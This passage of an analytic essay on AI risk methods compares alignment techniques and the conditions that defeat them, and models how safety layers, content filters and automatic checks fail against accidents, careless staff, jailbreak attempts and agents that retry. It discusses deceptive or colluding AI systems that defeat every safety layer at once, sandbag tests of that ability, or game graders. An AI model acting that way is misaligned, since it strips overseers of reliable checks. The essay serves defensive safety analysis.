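They then listed seven conditions in which a technique might have a non-negligible chance of failing, and judged each combination of technique and condition from the literature, without running experiments.

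| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
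| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback fails under all of these except collusion. These three techniques also cost developers the least, but combining them would add little protection against the other five conditions.

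Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition on the list that clearly defeats both. Pairing them provides the kind of tailored diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommended, but nobody has shown that debate works in practice or that it can be combined with the usual way of training models. Scientist AI is vulnerable to the fewest conditions on the list, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

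Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table can't be used to estimate the probability of failure because it treats a slight chance of failure the same as near certainty. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition may also fail on different occasions when that condition holds. The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which could fail differently from all seven techniques. The table also indicates that deception and collusion aren't problems for iterated amplification, but the text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Still, unlike a claim to have "several layers", the analysis identifies overlaps that a developer can test for.

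### Can an adversary make unrelated layers fail together?

Critics of this kind of analysis object that correlations measured in advance don't predict how safety layers will fail against an intelligent adversary. Two layers may have nothing in common and never have failed together, but a capable enough system could study both and defeat them at the same time. Dung and Mai list collusion and early deception, but treat them as conditions that either hold or don't, even though a deceptive system could help bring about some of the other conditions on the list.

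The usual reply is that a system has to be able to do this, and many systems can't. The force of the objection depends on how likely that ability is. Suppose each layer misses a dangerous action 10 per cent of the time, independently, unless the system can defeat every layer at once:

| Chance that the system can defeat all layers at once | One layer fails | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
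| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

At 5 per cent, a second layer prevents more than half of the failures, but a third adds little. At 50 per cent, even the second layer prevents very few. Adding more ordinary layers cannot bring the risk below the figure in the first column.

Finding out which layers overlap is therefore worthwhile for systems that can't yet coordinate such failures. It also helps somewhat against more capable ones, because a system trying to get past every layer will find a way sooner if the layers share a weakness. But a developer may not know when a model has moved from the second row towards the third. A model that can defeat all the layers might also have reason to do badly on a test of that ability.

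### Building a system that isn't an opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew a more radical conclusion in a mid-2010s essay on what he called the non-adversarial principle. He argued that a design should not depend on outwitting the system. If some part of an AI is searching for ways around its safeguards, the designers have already made a mistake, even if the safeguards hold. A more intelligent system may find a route that its designers never thought of, so they can't be confident that they have blocked every route.

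A designer who expects conflict with an AI asks how to guard its off switch so that the AI can't disable it. Yudkowsky wants the designer to ask first how to build an AI that doesn't want to disable the switch, though he doesn't object to guarding it as well. Similarly, a nuclear plant has a containment building in case the core melts, but its operators don't let the core melt just because they expect the building to hold.

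Ordinary engineering uses similar ideas. Kletz wanted plants to hold less of a dangerous chemical before they added more protection against leaks, and designers who follow ISO 14119 first try to remove a worker's reason for defeating a guard. These designers can check the result by weighing the chemical or watching how people work, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check what an AI system is aiming for.

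The main criticism comes from Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who argued in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) that developers should make their safety measures hold even if a model is misaligned and deliberately tries to subvert them. On this view, a developer who can't tell whether a model is an opponent should prepare for the possibility that it is. The reward-seeking results support this argument, because a model that only does what its grader rewards can look just like one with good aims.

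The principle may also exclude useful methods. In a debate, one of the AIs may have to argue for a falsehood, so a strict reading would forbid training that AI to win. But debate is one of the two methods in the most promising pair in Dung and Mai's table.

In response to the objection that an AI system's aims can't be verified, Yudkowsky argues that developers who don't know whether they are building an opponent shouldn't build one more intelligent than themselves. His critics reply that companies are building more capable systems anyway, so safeguards that work for a few more years are worth having. The two sides disagree less about today's models than about what to do once a lack of capability no longer limits the harm models can do. Until then, developers can act on both positions by guarding against a hostile model while changing the training that rewards models for pleasing a grader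 at users' expense.

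## Which risk method fits which AI hazard?

One AI product can face honest mistakes, impatient staff and deliberate attackers, so its developer may need several risk methods. The choice depends on where the demands on a safeguard come from. Four questions about that source usually settle it:

1. Does it observe the safeguard? A person can see which requests a filter blocks, but a rainstorm can't. A training process counts as observing if it reinforces whatever a grader misses.
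2. Does it gain when the safeguard fails? Some people gain only from getting past the safeguard and would be horrified by an accident. Others want the harm itself.
3. Can it retry cheaply? Rewording a request takes seconds, while breaking into a vault takes planning and may end in prison.
4. Does what it learns spread? Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, but a burglar's skill with a drill is harder to pass on.

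| Source of the demands | Observes the safeguard? | What it gains | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults, weather and honest mistakes | No | Nothing | Failure rates, fault trees, LOPA |
| People who cut corners | Yes | Time or convenience, but not the accident | Incentive design, audit |
| Attackers, and misaligned systems that can recognise their safeguards | Yes | The harm, or an aim that leads to it | Effort tests, worst-case analysis, games |

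When the hazard is an attacker, the most important factors are whether the attacker can retry and whether successful attacks spread to other attackers. If attackers can retry easily, the developer should measure how much effort a successful attack takes, not how often a single attempt succeeds. If successful attacks spread, how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses may matter more. If an attacker gets only one try, the developer can plan for the worst attack that a specified attacker could carry out. Game-theoretic models help when the developer knows roughly what the attacker wants and can do.

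A developer who can't tell whether a safeguard will face random demands or an attacker can do the calculation for both. If the safeguard is good enough even against an attacker, the answer doesn't matter. If it is good enough only against random demands, the developer should find out more or assume an attacker.

### Where failure rates work

The safety record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is well suited to analysis by failure rates. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver. These figures imply about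 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo made this comparison itself, and Loupia advises some caution about the method. A study by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, found a smaller difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Hughes (2026) warns in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, enough for a useful estimate. If the crashes happened at random, the true rate is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, well below the human figure.

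The estimate is useful because people in ordinary traffic aren't looking for the car's weaknesses. A child who runs into the road hasn't picked a moment when the sensors are dirty. If Waymo expands to a snowy city, it will have to collect new data, but how heavily the snow falls won't depend on how well the software handles it.

Suppose that a certain arrangement of objects at a junction always makes the car crash, and that cars meet it by chance once in 10 million miles. It would have caused about 27 crashes in 271 million miles. Someone who discovered it could recreate it and crash every car that came past. If all the cars ran the same software, the trick would work on the whole fleet, whereas a trick that fools one human driver may not fool the next. The 82 per cent figure would still be correct for past driving, but Waymo couldn't use it to predict the following month.

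Waymo would then need to know how long a skilled tester takes to find such an arrangement and how quickly its engineers can fix the fault. Protecting the driving software from theft would also protect passengers, because an attacker with a stolen copy and a simulator could make thousands of attempts unseen, while one who experiments in the street risks arrest with every attempt.

Other drivers could change the crash rate without wanting a crash. Drivers who learn that robotaxis always give way may start cutting in front of them to save a few seconds. Waymo could miss this if it averaged the crash rate over many years, so it would have to look for a trend.

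### One filter and three hazards

Suppose a company sells hospital pharmacies an AI chemistry assistant that calculates doses and explains how drugs react. Before a user sees an answer, a filter takes 20 seconds to recalculate any dose in it and check it for help with chemical weapons.

The assistant calculates 100,000 doses a year and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong, or ten a year. In tests on a sample of such errors, the filter missed 5 per cent. If nobody interferes with the filter, about one dangerous dose gets past it every two years. An analyst can use the 5 per cent as the filter's probability of failure on demand (PFD) in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and can count a pharmacist who checks the dose as another layer if the two checks are independent.

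But staff dislike the 20-second wait and switch the filter off when they are busy. They do this for only 10 per cent of doses. Because hurried people type careless requests, these include 30 per cent of the dangerous errors. The share of errors that gets through is then

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.335,

or about 3.4 a year. The company could spend its money on a more accurate filter or on a faster one:

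| | Dangerous errors made while the filter is off | Errors the filter misses while on | Dangerous doses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present filter | 30% | 5% | 3.4 |
| More accurate filter | 30% | 1% | 3.1 |
| Faster filter that staff rarely switch off | 3% | 5% | 0.8 |

Here the company needs logs that show when the filter was off and which doses staff calculated during that time.

The filter might also miss 5 per cent of a standard set of weapons requests, but the company can't use that figure as a failure probability for a user who wants to make a weapon, because this user can keep rewording the request. The company instead hires testers, who need 40 hours on average to find wording that gets past the filter. It can then credit the filter with delaying people who have the testers' skills and access by about 40 hours.

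The company should also assume that the filter has failed and ask what the assistant would then reveal. If pharmacies don't need detailed weapons chemistry, the company could use a model that never learned it, though this would not prevent wrong doses.

| Hazard | Credit for the filter | Evidence | What would cancel the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a wrong dose by mistake | It catches 95% of dangerous errors | Tests on typical errors | A new version of the assistant that makes different errors |
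| Staff switch the filter off | The same 95%, but only while it is on | Logs, and interviews about why staff switch it off | A busier pharmacy or a slower filter |
| A user seeks a weapon | 40 hours of skilled work | Attacks by testers with stated skills and access | A published jailbreak |

A change that reduces one hazard can increase another. Suppose a stricter filter takes the testers 80 hours to beat but also blocks more harmless answers. If irritated staff then switch it off so often that 45 per cent of the dangerous errors go unchecked, dangerous doses rise from 3.4 to 4.8 a year. A weapon seeker with access to a pharmacy's account could also switch it off and avoid the 80 hours of work. The company should split the filter in two, so that staff can skip the dose check in an emergency but can't turn off the weapons check.

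### What do published methods assume about demands?

Some researchers assume that demands stay the same whatever the safeguards are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They calculated the probability that each test query would produce a dangerous answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They then took the ten riskiest queries and extrapolated how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. If p is the probability for the riskiest of n queries, their formula is

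−log p = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that fit the test results.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 works once in 100 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 works once in ten. A model that never failed in a small test could therefore fail easily on some query after release.

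Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk across 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Bridges and colleagues expect about the same accuracy from the inputs to layer of protection analysis (LOPA). But the forecasting method requires later queries to come from the same mix as the test queries. An attacker who knew that a query worked once in ten tries would repeat it, which would change the mix. Jones and colleagues state that they studied "non-adaptive adversaries".

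*PosteriorBench* (2026) also uses a fixed mix. It compares ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study the behaviour before release. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has enough genuine examples and then trains the model on them. Such examples would help the pharmacy company see what its assistant's wrong doses look like, but they are less useful for predicting what an attacker will type.

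Models of misuse let more quantities vary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate how AI changes these figures, including whether it draws in less skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although more people may try if success is more likely.

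An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and each attacker makes one attempt a year:

| | Attackers a year | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are hard | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Attacks are easy | 500 | 9% | 45 |
| Average | 300 | 5% | 23 |

Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average chance of success gives 300 × 0.05 = 15 successful attacks, but the true average is 23. The difference of eight is the covariance between the number of attacks and their chance of success, which is positive because weak safeguards attract more attackers. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar covariance between two security layers.

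In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards change how many attackers give up, but not the number of attempts a year or the content and order of attackers' requests. Real attackers might skip a well-guarded question and look up the answer elsewhere, or ask for the same information in smaller pieces.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues more directly discuss demands that an adversary chooses in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They adapt fault trees and event trees from the nuclear and aerospace industries, but warn that ordinary failure-rate calculations are not enough when a system can discover and exploit new ways to fail. Because data are scarce, assessors place each risk in a broad band of likelihood instead of calculating an exact probability. To choose the band, they can multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses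 it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Murray and colleagues quote this formula.

Suppose these chances are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.02. If the developer removes a safeguard and the chance of harm rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the formula gives 0.1. But people may be more willing to try something that works half the time, so the 0.2 chance that they try should probably rise too. Assessors can make that change, but they have to think of it themselves.

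Wisakanto and colleagues also separate hazards of competence, where a system succeeds at something harmful, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something useful. Attack methods don't always suit the first kind, nor failure rates the second. An AI agent that skilfully deletes backups because someone told it to free disk space is competent, but its behaviour may be unrelated to the safeguards. A customer who exploits a chatbot's bad arithmetic to get an undeserved refund is a strategic hazard, even though the chatbot is incompetent.

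| Method | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The number of queries | The mix of queries |
| *PosteriorBench* | The way of finding rare examples | The mix of conversations |
| Murray and colleagues | Numbers of attackers and attempts, success rates and damage | No measured link between the number of attackers and the success rate |
| Clymer and colleagues | The time an attack takes, and so who gives up | The number of attempts, and the order of requests |
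| Wisakanto and colleagues | Anything the assessors include | The likelihood band, until assessors revise it |

Developers have no standard for choosing among these methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of model suits which class of AI risk. Most current models show one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. Modellers could add the responses of attackers and defenders, but would then have to estimate many more quantities. They could instead keep the models simple and revise them often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money for this.

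Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model to suit the decision it supports. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk is above a limit may need cautious upper estimates, while a company comparing two safeguards may need to know only which is better. This is sensible, but the choice should also depend on the source of the demands on the safeguards. The pharmacy company might ask whether the risk is acceptable for both wrong doses and weapons, and would still need a different method for each.

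They also suggest running several models and trusting a result more if models built on different assumptions agree. This works only if the models differ in the assumption that matters. Five models that all treat attacks as random could agree closely and still be wrong for the same reason.

### When a hazard changes class after release

A hazard can become strategic without any change to the product. Suppose a pharmacy worker notices that an abbreviation makes the assistant multiply a dose by 1,000 and that the filter misses the mistake. At first, the fault occurs only when someone happens to use the abbreviation. After the worker posts the abbreviation online, an employee with a grudge could use it to make a dangerous dose look approved. The company can no longer use the old error rate to estimate this risk.

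The company may be able to detect the change. If an average of 0.5 dangerous doses a year get past the filter at random, the chance of two or more in a given month is about 1 in 1,200. Two in one month could still have an innocent cause, such as a faulty update, but would be a good reason to ask the four questions again. Other warning signs include the same unusual wording from unrelated accounts, and failures concentrated in the hours when the filter is off.

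Developers should also ask the questions again when they give a model new tools, open it to a new group of customers or retrain it. For example, an estimate of attacker effort based on account bans no longer applies if the developer releases the model's weights.

Hazards can also become easier to handle. If the faster filter gives staff no reason to switch it off, the company can again estimate the number of dangerous doses from the errors the filter misses. It should still check the logs, because staff could start switching the filter off again during a busy winter or after a slower version is installed.

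### Heavy use without an attacker

Heavy use alone can produce enough failures to make a popular product appear to be under attack. Suppose one answer in 10 million contains a dangerous mistake. A test of 100,000 answers would have a 99 per cent chance of finding none, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 100 such mistakes daily.

Ordinary use by many customers resembles a search for failures because they try many different things. But if each person who encounters a failure moves on, nobody collects the failures or reuses them. Failure rates then still work, provided the developer multiplies them by the actual amount of use. A forecast like that of Jones and colleagues suits this case well, as long as customers keep asking similar kinds of questions.

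The situation changes when users retry until they get the answer they want. Suppose a pharmacist would like to give a medicine in one large dose, and the assistant correctly advises against it 95 per cent of the time. If the pharmacist asks up to ten times and stops at the first yes, the chance of getting bad advice is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40,

assuming that the answers are independent. The pharmacist doesn't want to hurt anyone, but has turned a 5 per cent error rate into a 40 per cent one.

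An AI agent can retry until a safety check fails, much faster than a person can. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep revising a treatment plan until it passes an automatic safety check, and the check wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 20. An agent that produces only unsafe plans will need 20 attempts on average to get one through. The hospital should therefore measure how often an unsafe plan passes per task, not per attempt. It can also limit the number of retries, send the plan to a person after several failures, and add a final check whose results the agent never sees.
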